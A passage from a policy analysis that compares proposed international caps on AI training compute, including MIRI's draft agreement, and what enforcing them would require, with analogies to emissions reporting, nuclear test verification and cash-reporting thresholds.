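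The US federal rules, which a new administration revoked in January 2025, also required cloud companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s with very fast networks and to check the identity of foreign customers. These companies already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such monitoring as ready to use. It works best at high thresholds, because a year's rental of 8,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP, is a conspicuous order, while ten months on a single H100, enough for 10^22 FLOP, is hard to tell apart from other small customers' use.

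### Caps at 10^27 and 10^25

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that limits on AI should be hard and as unambiguous as possible, and that compute is far easier to control than software capabilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, he would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and require a license from 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and others, uses the same two numbers.

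*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also regulate hardware by its speed, starting at 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) respectively. At 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, 100 H100s would take four years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so *A Narrow Path* leaves a comfortable margin. Under Aguirre's limit, an unregulated cluster could pass the licensing threshold in about five months but would need 40 years to reach the cap.

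The two proposals set the same caps but would enforce them differently. *A Narrow Path* includes on-site inspectors, surveillance from satellites and aircraft, and monitoring of power use. Aguirre relies more on controlling the chips, with a register of their locations, cryptographic proof of what they have computed, and switches that can disable them.

Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training above 10^25 FLOP. Their plan includes inspectors, cameras, and chips that need a renewable license to keep working and that stop automatically after a set number of operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list no measures in the plan for finding hidden sites, even though its cap is a hundredth of the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

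The next table compares these texts with the draft agreement from MIRI. The entries for the first three proposals follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Text | Level (FLOP) | Who must report or ask permission | Hardware on a register | Who may enter | Limits on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Duties from 10^26 | Large developers, about safety plans and incidents | None | No routine inspectors | None |
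| EU AI Act | Duties from 10^25 | Developers, about risks and incidents | None | No routine inspectors | None |
| Aguirre | License from 10^25, ban above 10^27 | Developers, before training | Chips and their locations | No inspectors listed | No monitoring of researchers listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | License from 10^25, ban above 10^27 | Developers, before training | Chips and their locations | Inspectors | No monitoring of researchers listed |
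| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10^25 | Cloud companies check who their customers are | New chips, tracked from production | Inspectors, also at short notice | No monitoring of researchers listed |
| MIRI | Approval from 10^22, ban above 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | Every developer above 10^22, with code and data | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | American and Chinese inspectors, with continuing access | Training methods, decentralized training, chip design and manufacture |

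Koopmanschap and Barten sort enforcement measures into 34 types. Aguirre's proposal contains 8 of them, *A Narrow Path* and Al Ramiah's plan contain 10 each, and MIRI's agreement contains 26. The number of measures hardly changes between caps of 10^27 and 10^25, but more than doubles at 10^24. MIRI's agreement is also the most detailed text, a complete treaty with fifteen articles, which partly explains its higher count.

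### Permission to train under MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft in full. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would handle daily operations.

Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. For a larger run, the developer must submit all the training code and data and an estimate of total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can pause the run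 if the model shows worrying abilities.

This is a lot of supervision for the smallest runs covered. One server with eight H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, using 8-bit numbers at the 50% utilization that Scher and colleagues assume. The technical body could ease the burden by presuming approval for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, and could allow runs above the cap for such uses.

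The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training applies to models that already exist when the agreement starts. Only the added compute counts towards the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a government can't stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.

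The post-training limit is poorly matched to the registration threshold. Two unregistered servers with a total of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the training cap of 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach the post-training limit. Their owner could also start from a model much stronger than any the agreement would allow the owner to train.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty, has the same training thresholds but is less intrusive. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It treats a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as approved if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency also doesn't share what it learns about legal runs, whereas under MIRI's later agreement it passes everything on to the American and Chinese governments.

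### Registering and moving the chips

The agreement gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, enter it in a register and place it in a monitored facility. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and governments update it at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until someone destroys it under supervision.

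Data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their owners install the monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities. The owners retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The technical body can also tell a country to concentrate its chips further if there are too many sites to monitor.

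This would leave inspectors few sites to visit regularly, even though a threshold of 16 chips covers many owners. But it would shift much of the burden to those owners. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory with slightly more chips would have to give up its server room and connect remotely to a monitored building. Governments might also have to pay compensation, and Scher and colleagues suggest subsidized electricity as an inducement.

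Chips in smaller groups can stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them into a larger cluster. Governments only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales for signs that someone is doing so. Scher and colleagues considered a register of every such chip but decided against it, because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered.

### Monitoring tools at declared sites

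MIRI's agreement provides for the same inspectors, cameras, meters and repeated computations as the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. It also allows mechanisms inside the chips, including one that lets the Executive Council switch the chips off remotely. Chips that inspectors can't check must stay off. Military and intelligence sites can have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

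The technical body can also limit what the chips can do. For example, a data center with slow cables could still serve customers but could not train large models efficiently. This restriction has weakened since developers learned to train over ordinary internet connections.

Many of the less intrusive tools are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. H100 chips already count their own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

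Engineers have proposed two designs that are more secure. One spreads up to 10,000 tiny locks across the chip, each of which blocks essential functions once a licensed amount of computing runs out. The locks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other puts a second processor in a sealed case, where it checks all data going into and out of the AI chip. Such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would be another four years before enough of them were in use. But Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Until then, enforcing a cap requires either inspectors on site or leaving chips idle.

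Even if monitoring covers every chip, inspectors must detect much smaller training runs under a lower cap. A data center with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would need 290 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, which would be hard to miss. It could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, or in a month on 1% of its chips. A power meter for the whole building would hardly register the activity of that 1%, so inspectors would need to know what individual groups of chips were doing. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take the full data center only about four minutes.

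Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so monitors could focus on training and leave ordinary use alone. But AI models now do a growing share of AI research. If monitors also had to check whether customers were using models for forbidden research, they would have to read what people ask the models to do, whatever the level of the training cap.

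### Limits on research

The agreement restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralized training that could avoid monitoring, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body decides which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Countries may not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, remains legal.

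To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. How intrusive these checks are depends on whom they cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

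Scher and colleagues want to slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, because otherwise ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. A single invention can speed up this fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

People who report violations, and their families, would be protected from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from speaking, and member countries would offer them asylum. The protection would also cover contractors and suppliers, who may be the only outsiders to see a small hidden site.

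A country that suspects a hidden site abroad can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Once the Executive Council agrees, the host country has to open the site within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A country has to accept up to 20 such inspections a year, whereas a random search of American businesses under the same cap of 10^24 would take about 91,000 visits a year. Challenge inspections can therefore only follow up specific suspicions, and each country's own authorities would have to do most of the searching.

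The Executive Council also has to approve an inspection unanimously. As long as the United States and China are its only members, each can veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other side still wouldn't know whether there was a hidden site. MIRI's agreement relies instead on the two countries' intelligence agencies and on the threat of sanctions or, as a last resort, military action. The earlier draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority of a 15-member council.

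### The memory limit of 2026

MIRI's agreement originally defined a cluster only by its computing speed. The definition already covered separate machines working together over a network, but a site below 16 H100-equivalents did not have to be registered. If inspectors found such a site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit after simulating such runs, requiring sites to register if their chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. In the most common form of decentralized training, every site holds a whole copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model or more sites. MIRI calculates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites.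 More sites also mean more technicians who could report the operation.

The amendment somewhat broadens the register but doesn't change any training threshold. It helps less at MIRI's own cap, because its calculation concerns frontier-scale runs spread over tens of thousands of sites, while a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only one or two sites.

### Why MIRI set its thresholds so low

MIRI admits that easier monitoring is an argument for higher thresholds, and that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centers with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They rejected a threshold below 16 chips partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

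MIRI proposes a low cap anyway, mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Researchers can use the size of a training run to predict how well a model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. Their formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay fixed, but both keep improving. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

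MIRI also thinks that existing models may already be close to having dangerous abilities. AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI wanted the cap to account for the progress expected before the agreement came into force. It still calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available at the start.

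These are reasons for a low cap, but they don't make it enforceable. If 16-chip clusters often escape notice, honest developers will comply with the 10^24 cap while a determined evader can exceed it, up to what the largest cluster it can hide allows. MIRI would presumably reply that even an imperfectly enforced low cap slows most developers and makes violations slower and riskier.

### Effects of a ban and effects of a low number

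At 10^25 FLOP, the EU requires a risk assessment, Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would require a license, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid the training run. Since the threshold is the same in each case, the differences in intrusiveness must come from the kind of rule.

A reporting duty needs less checking than a cap because most developers want to sell their models. Once a model is on the market, outsiders can test it and estimate its compute, even if the developer has reported nothing. A regulator that overlooks a model can still demand the report later. Someone who breaks a cap has a strong reason to keep the model secret, and a single missed run could defeat the cap's purpose. That is why searches for hidden sites and asylum for whistleblowers appear in proposals for a ban and not in the American or European laws. The demand for two foreign signatures on each run comes instead from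 distrust between the United States and China.

Lowering the cap mainly extends the rules to owners with fewer chips. Registration starts at about 100 or 1,000 H100s in the proposals with a cap of 10^27, and at 16 in MIRI's proposal, which has a lower cap. If MIRI raised its cap to 10^27 and changed nothing else, the coalition would still track new chips, station inspectors in large data centers and restrict research. But a cluster would need about 20,000 H100s to break the cap within two years, so university laboratories could keep their servers. A reporting duty at 10^24, by contrast, would cover perhaps 40 developers and create a good deal of paperwork, but nobody would have to move any chips.

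Whether a ban needs limits on research depends on how long it is meant to last. A permanent cap at 10^27 would also need them if its supporters wanted to keep the same capabilities out of reach. A lower cap makes these limits more urgent, because less progress is needed before consumer hardware can do the forbidden training.

### Consumer hardware

Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions a lower chip limit than MIRI's agreement. A note in the draft treaty says that 16 chips is twice the limit the book mentions as clearly safe, which implies a limit of eight. Scher and colleagues also mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later threshold. Eight H100s would take about five months to exceed the post-training limit.

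Both numbers have led to arguments about whether ordinary people would have to register their computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal between 48 and 160 home computers. It would take about 75 RTX 5090s, the fastest gaming cards, to reach the speed limit. The memory limit is stricter. If the memory on gaming cards counts, 40 of these cards would reach it, at a launch price of about $80,000 in total. Hardly any household owns that many, but a visual-effects studio might, and it would have to register even if it never trained a model.

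Home computers could also come under MIRI's agreement if they are linked, because its definition of a covered cluster includes any chips "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart they are. The volunteers' and company's machines that trained Pluralis-8B had a combined speed of about 40 H100s. They would have counted as a covered cluster, which has to be in a monitored facility, so the agreement would in effect make volunteer training on this scale illegal. It would not affect someone using the same kind of gaming card alone.

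In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter argued that the threshold was needlessly strict. The commenter calculated that 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, and that 64 would take about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. To the commenter, 64 seemed safe enough because no existing model had caused a catastrophe. MIRI's side replied that most of the disagreement was about the cap. Someone who considers 5 × 10^26 FLOP safe can exempt far larger clusters than someone who wants a cap of 10^24.

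### Does controlling AI compute mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology rejects the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a misleading name for a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. *It's Just Distributed Computing* calls AI a general function of distributed computing. In a conference abstract on the same argument, he writes that governing AI would require awareness of "nearly all manifestations of computing", which would mean regulating data, chips, the internet, cloud companies and software together.

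*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* objects more narrowly that AI chips have many legitimate uses, and that there is probably no technical way to stop only the dangerous ones without intruding on everyone else's privacy. Its author reached this conclusion after spending months looking for such a method. The slow progress on secure chips supports this conclusion for now.

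The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* summarizes the usual reply that large-scale compute differs from computing in general because outsiders can detect and measure it and few companies supply it. Scher and colleagues add that today's AI chips have large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, which let inspectors tell them from phone chips made in the same factories.

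Mueller's claim seems wrong for a cap of 10^27, because an enforcer can ignore any cluster below 20,000 H100s, which excludes nearly all of the world's computers. His claim becomes more plausible as the cap falls. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they use computing speed instead and expect every supercomputer to be covered, whatever its purpose. Their agreement also controls exports of advanced non-AI chips to countries that haven't joined.

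*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* covers chips that can be used to build AI systems above a "Danger Threshold", so a lower threshold covers more kinds of chips. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, negotiators could reasonably limit the definition to data-center chips. At 10^22, it would include gaming cards, since four of them can do that much training in a year. Enforcers would then need to know about a lot of ordinary hardware, though they would not need the control over data, websites and most software that Mueller suggests they would.

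### The case against a long pause

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's agreement) worries more about how long a cap lasts than about its level. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he expects a pause to become permanent by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe. Training also keeps getting cheaper. Based on one estimate of the human brain's computation, he thinks 10^24 FLOP, which is also MIRI's cap, should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. He put the cost of that much compute at about $1 million.

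Even if an international ban raised the cost of producing chips by 1,000%, about ten years of progress at the usual rate could cancel out the increase. Algorithms improve faster still, often through small experiments and published ideas, so stopping that progress would mean policing what researchers write. Countries would also be tempted to break the agreement. Barnett points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and a country that developed advanced AI alone would gain far more than a tax haven does. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain.

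Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to centralize chips, monitor training and track researchers. They propose international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. They also think having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control a superintelligence. Only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this comparison persuasive. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but didn't think the evidence for one was strong enough.

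The research limits address this problem more directly, since they are meant to keep training from needing so little compute that governments have to monitor everyone. But even at the 50% yearly improvement in algorithms that Rahman assumes for a halt, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within about 11 years to keep capabilities from growing, and a cap of 10^27 within about 28. Scher and colleagues want to be able to continue the halt for decades. Unless the research limits work much better than Rahman assumes, governments would have to choose between letting capabilities grow and monitoring consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

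## Records of other regimes that set or lowered a threshold

Governments have set thresholds for many other activities, and in a few cases officials have worked out what a lower threshold would require. Three such cases concern greenhouse-gas emissions, underground nuclear tests and cash payments. None of them can be used to estimate the cost of enforcing and verifying a compute cap, but each has a feature that a cap would also have at certain levels.

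### Greenhouse-gas reporting

In 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide how much a factory, power station or landfill could emit before its owner must report the emissions every year. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) compares four thresholds, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year or the equivalent in other gases. Costs are in 2006 dollars.

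| Threshold (tonnes a year) | Facilities reporting | Emissions reported (million tonnes) | Share of US emissions | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,269 | 3,738 | 53% | $88 million | $69 million |
| 25,000 | 10,152 | 3,827 | 54% | $132 million | $89 million |
| 10,000 | 16,718 | 3,861 | 55% | $160 million | $120 million |
| 1,000 | 54,229 | 3,926 | 56% | $398 million | $286 million |

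EPA chose 25,000 tonnes. The next table gives what each step down would have bought in the first year.

| Step (tonnes a year) | Extra facilities | Extra emissions reported | Extra cost | Cost per extra tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 25,000 | 3,883 | 89 million tonnes | $44 million | $0.49 |
| 25,000 to 10,000 | 6,566 | 34 million tonnes | $28 million | $0.83 |
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 37,511 | 65 million tonnes | $238 million | $3.65 |

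(EPA gives $2.70 for the last step, but that figure measures the whole drop from 25,000 to 1,000 tonnes.)

A hundredfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of facilities by nearly nine and the first-year cost by 4.5, but raises the share of emissions covered by only three percentage points, because there are so many small sources. Facilities that report at the highest threshold emit about 600,000 tonnes a year on average, while those added only at the lowest threshold emit about 1,700.

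The number of facilities covered would rise faster still below 1,000 tonnes. EPA roughly estimated that 350,000 facilities emit more than 100 tonnes a year. A 100-tonne threshold would cover large office and apartment buildings, hotels and big shops, and EPA rejected it partly because it would burden so many small sources.

A lower threshold also raises costs for owners it doesn't cover, because they have to find out whether it covers them. EPA put this cost at $0.4 million for a threshold of 100,000 tonnes and $69 million for a threshold of 1,000 tonnes, where it was more than a sixth of the first-year total. Even at the chosen threshold, EPA (2014) expected about 30,000 facilities to estimate their emissions and only about 10,100 of them to be subject to the rule. A low registration threshold for chips would create similar work for universities and visual-effects studios, which would have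 to add up the speed and memory of all their machines.

Two of EPA's assumptions limit how far these figures apply to enforcement. EPA assumed that a given kind of facility costs the same at every threshold, so the cost curve follows the number of facilities. It also put the government's cost at $17 million a year for all four thresholds. A constant government cost may be realistic when owners certify their own figures and officials check them remotely, but hardly for a regime that sends inspectors. The table is therefore much better evidence about the burden on owners than on an enforcer.

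The choice of measuring method made a bigger difference than the threshold. At 25,000 tonnes, EPA compared its chosen mix of methods with two alternatives:

| Method | Average uncertainty | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard factors for each fuel or process | 19.7% | $73 million |
| Chosen mix of methods | 9.4% | $132 million |
| Continuous monitors at every facility | 7.0% | $1,031 million |

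Continuous monitors would have cost nearly eight times as much as the chosen mix of methods, while lowering the threshold from 25,000 tonnes to 1,000 would only have tripled the cost. If compute rules are similar, the choice between accepting developers' figures and monitoring every site could affect the cost more than a tenfold change in the cap.

The forecast of 10,152 facilities was in the right range. ESG Dive reports that the program covered more than 8,000 companies and other entities when the government moved to abolish it. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of sources. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the repeal was still pending in August 2026 and that many oil and gas companies wanted to keep the program but weaken its rules for measuring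 methane. One consultant had predicted that a new method would raise some companies' reported methane four- to tenfold. Changing the counting rules can evidently matter as much as changing the threshold. The same would be true of a compute cap if regulators decided to include the compute used to train the original model in a fine-tuned model's total.

### Underground nuclear tests

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests at or below 150 kilotons (kt). A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kt. Many people wanted a much lower limit or a complete ban, so Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment how small a test American instruments could reliably catch. The office's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) answers the question for four ranges of explosive yield.

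| Tests to rule out | Monitoring needed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, plus satellites and other national intelligence | High confidence, with no credible way to evade |
| Between 1–2 kt and 10 kt | Stations throughout the Soviet Union, rules for large chemical explosions, and restrictions on where and how tests take place | Most experts thought a limit of about 5 kt was feasible |
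| Below 1–2 kt | A dense network inside the country and better methods of identification | Detection possible, but nobody had shown that analysts could tell small muffled tests from other events |
| Tests of any size | No seismic network is enough | Some very small tests could always escape |

At low yields, the difficulty was mostly in identifying explosions. A station in Norway easily detected a 0.25 kt Soviet explosion from 3,800 kilometers away. If nobody tried to hide a test, stations outside the Soviet Union could detect and identify explosions as small as about 1 kt. But a treaty has to work against a country that does try to hide its tests, and allowing for this raised the smallest explosion that outside stations could monitor with confidence to about 10 kt.

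The most promising way to hide a test was to explode the bomb in a large underground cavity. This spreads the pressure over the cavity's walls and can make the low-frequency signal 70 times weaker. The signal then resembles those of small earthquakes and mining explosions, which are far more common than large ones. An evader could also set off a large mining charge at the same moment to explain the signal.

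Cavities for tests above 10 kt would have been too large to dig in secret. For tests from 1–2 kt up to 10 kt, the Office considered a suitable cavity feasible in salt, and for smaller tests, in granite and loose sediment as well. Smaller tests could therefore have been hidden in more places, just as a smaller cluster of chips fits in more buildings.

These levels are described in terms of equipment and access instead of dollars, but they imply a burden that rises in steps as the threshold falls. Above 10 kt, a country could do most of the monitoring from its own territory. Below 10 kt, it needed instruments on the other country's territory, advance notice of large mining explosions and the option to inspect them. Below 1–2 kt, adding stations might not have been enough. Each step made monitoring more intrusive because the signal was weak compared with other ground vibrations.

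Satellite searches for hidden chips reach a similar step at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, below which an enforcer needs the host country's help.

Large tests were easy to detect but hard to measure exactly. The rock under the Soviet test site transmitted shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so American formulas overestimated the size of Soviet tests unless analysts corrected for the difference. Official estimates were accurate to within a factor of two. The Office thought better methods could reduce that factor to 1.5, and test explosions of known size could reduce it to about 1.3. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kt, but about the same number of American tests also did when analysts used the same methods. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

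Regulators enforcing a compute cap would face similar disputes over runs just below the cap, especially if they had to rely on outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores, for example, are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The American government preferred to measure the largest tests with a cable in a hole next to the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable, and the speed of crushing shows the yield. This method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 above 50 kt, but it required foreign staff at the test site for every test and could not detect secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the US Senate consented to the 150-kt treaty only in September 1990, after negotiators had added extensive verification protocols. Reaching that point took 16 years, even though the limit was high and covered only two countries with a few known test sites.

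Experts also disagreed about whether imperfect monitoring was good enough for a complete ban. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, calls a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology can prove that nobody has carried out a very small test. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted this but thought a ban could be adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed the harm from tests too small to detect.

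Countries agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but the treaty has never entered into force. The plans for its monitoring network include 170 seismic stations and instruments that detect sound waves and airborne radioactive particles. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was probably smaller than 1 kt. This is a good detection record, but North Korea made no serious attempt to disguise the tests, so the record is weaker evidence that the network would detect the muffled tests that worried the Office in 1988. The treaty's on-site inspections, meant to settle doubtful cases, can't begin until it enters into force.

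### Cash reports near the Mexican border

American money-service businesses, such as shops that change pesos, cash checks or wire money, normally have to report cash transactions above $10,000. To fight money laundering by drug cartels, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) lowered the threshold to $200 for some of these businesses in March 2025. FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025) also required them to verify the identity of customers making such transactions. The order covered 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas and did not change the rules for banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025).

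Public figures for the number of extra reports are scarce, so the cost curve has to be inferred. Few people hand over $10,000 in cash at a check-cashing shop, but a week's wages or a month's rent easily exceeds $200. If a shop had 50 customers a day with transactions over $200 and each report took ten minutes, the paperwork would keep one employee busy full time. The burden probably stays low while the threshold is above most customers' transactions, then climbs steeply once the threshold falls to everyday amounts.

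Shops sued, and judges in two parts of the country blocked the $200 order. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld one of these blocks. It found that FinCEN had probably broken the rules for making regulations (Welsch, 2026, *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule*), and agreed that a business in the case would probably suffer irreparable harm (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs Block On FinCEN Border Cash Reporting Reqs*).

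The appeals court that covers Texas followed on December 7, 2026. Its chief judge wrote that FinCEN seemed to have "plucked the number out of thin air", according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). An internal memo the government cited in its defense listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, neither of them on the border.

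By then, FinCEN had already replaced the $200 order, in September 2025, with one that started at $1,000. It kept that threshold in March 2026 but applied it to parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, as FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains. A further renewal took effect in September 2026, and Newsroom America lists only New Mexico and Texas as its targets. Arizona and California are both in the western court's territory, so the July ruling may well explain why FinCEN dropped them. In November 2026, FinCEN also gave up a six-year-old plan to collect information on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

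The courts objected mainly to how FinCEN made the rule and chose the number, so these rulings don't prove that a $200 threshold is unworkable. An American agency that set a compute threshold without public comment or a documented reason could face the same objections, though Congress could avoid them by writing the number into law.

The closest equivalent in computing would be a rule that shops record the buyer of every $2,000 gaming card. An enforcer would need this rule for a cap of 10^22 FLOP because a few cards are enough to exceed it. Nearly all of the buyers would want the cards for games. Some of the others could avoid the rule by buying second-hand or in a country without it, much as a customer near the border could avoid the $200 threshold by going to a bank or to a shop in the next ZIP code.

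### How the curves compare with a compute cap

The emissions figures allow the most direct comparison, because they too cover several tenfold cuts.

| What grows | Range of the threshold | Increase for each tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities that report emissions | 100,000 to 10,000 tonnes | 2.7-fold |
| Facilities that report emissions | 10,000 to 1,000 tonnes | 3.2-fold |
| Facilities that report emissions | 1,000 to 100 tonnes | about 6.5-fold |
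| Known AI models | 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP | about threefold |
| Data centers large enough for a one-year run | 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | about fivefold |
| Random visits to find hidden chips | 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP | nine- to tenfold |

As the threshold falls, the number of AI models covered grows about as fast as the number of emitters did in the range that EPA studied closely, which makes the modest growth in the model counts more believable. But EPA's rough figure for 100 tonnes is a reason not to assume that the growth stays modest down to 10^22 FLOP, because the number of people covered can jump once a threshold reaches equipment that ordinary businesses own.

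The number of random visits grows faster because it depends on the size of the smallest violation an inspector has to find. EPA didn't have this problem because its purpose was to add up national emissions, and facilities emitting between 1,000 and 25,000 tonnes contributed only 1.4% of them. It could calculate the cost of covering each extra tonne, decide that the small sources weren't worth it, and still have nearly the same total. Cash reports are similar, since investigators can miss many small transactions and still trace a laundering operation from the rest. Enforcers of a compute cap can't ignore small violations if one forbidden run is enough to produce a dangerous model.

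Nuclear tests are a better match, because a single secret test could also matter a great deal. But they are easier to detect in some ways. An explosion sends out a seismic signal that the tester can weaken but not eliminate, and instruments in another country can record it, whereas a site just large enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP is practically invisible from abroad. A government that wants a new warhead may also need several tests, each of which might be detected, while a developer needs only one successful run and can then copy the model. A compute enforcer's main advantage is that a training run lasts for months, so an informant may report it before it ends.

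The Office of Technology Assessment suggested lowering the limit on nuclear tests in phases. The United States and the Soviet Union would start at 10 kt, which they could already verify, but build a network designed for 1–2 kt. After operating it for some years, they would know how well it worked and could lower the limit accordingly. Negotiators could do the same with compute by starting with a high cap and building the chip register and inspectorate for a lower one.

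The pace of lowering a compute cap would be harder to control, however, because a cap meant to hold back a given capability has to keep falling as algorithms improve, even if the enforcer cannot yet monitor the lower level. The two countries could have waited to lower their limit until their instruments were good enough, since a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.
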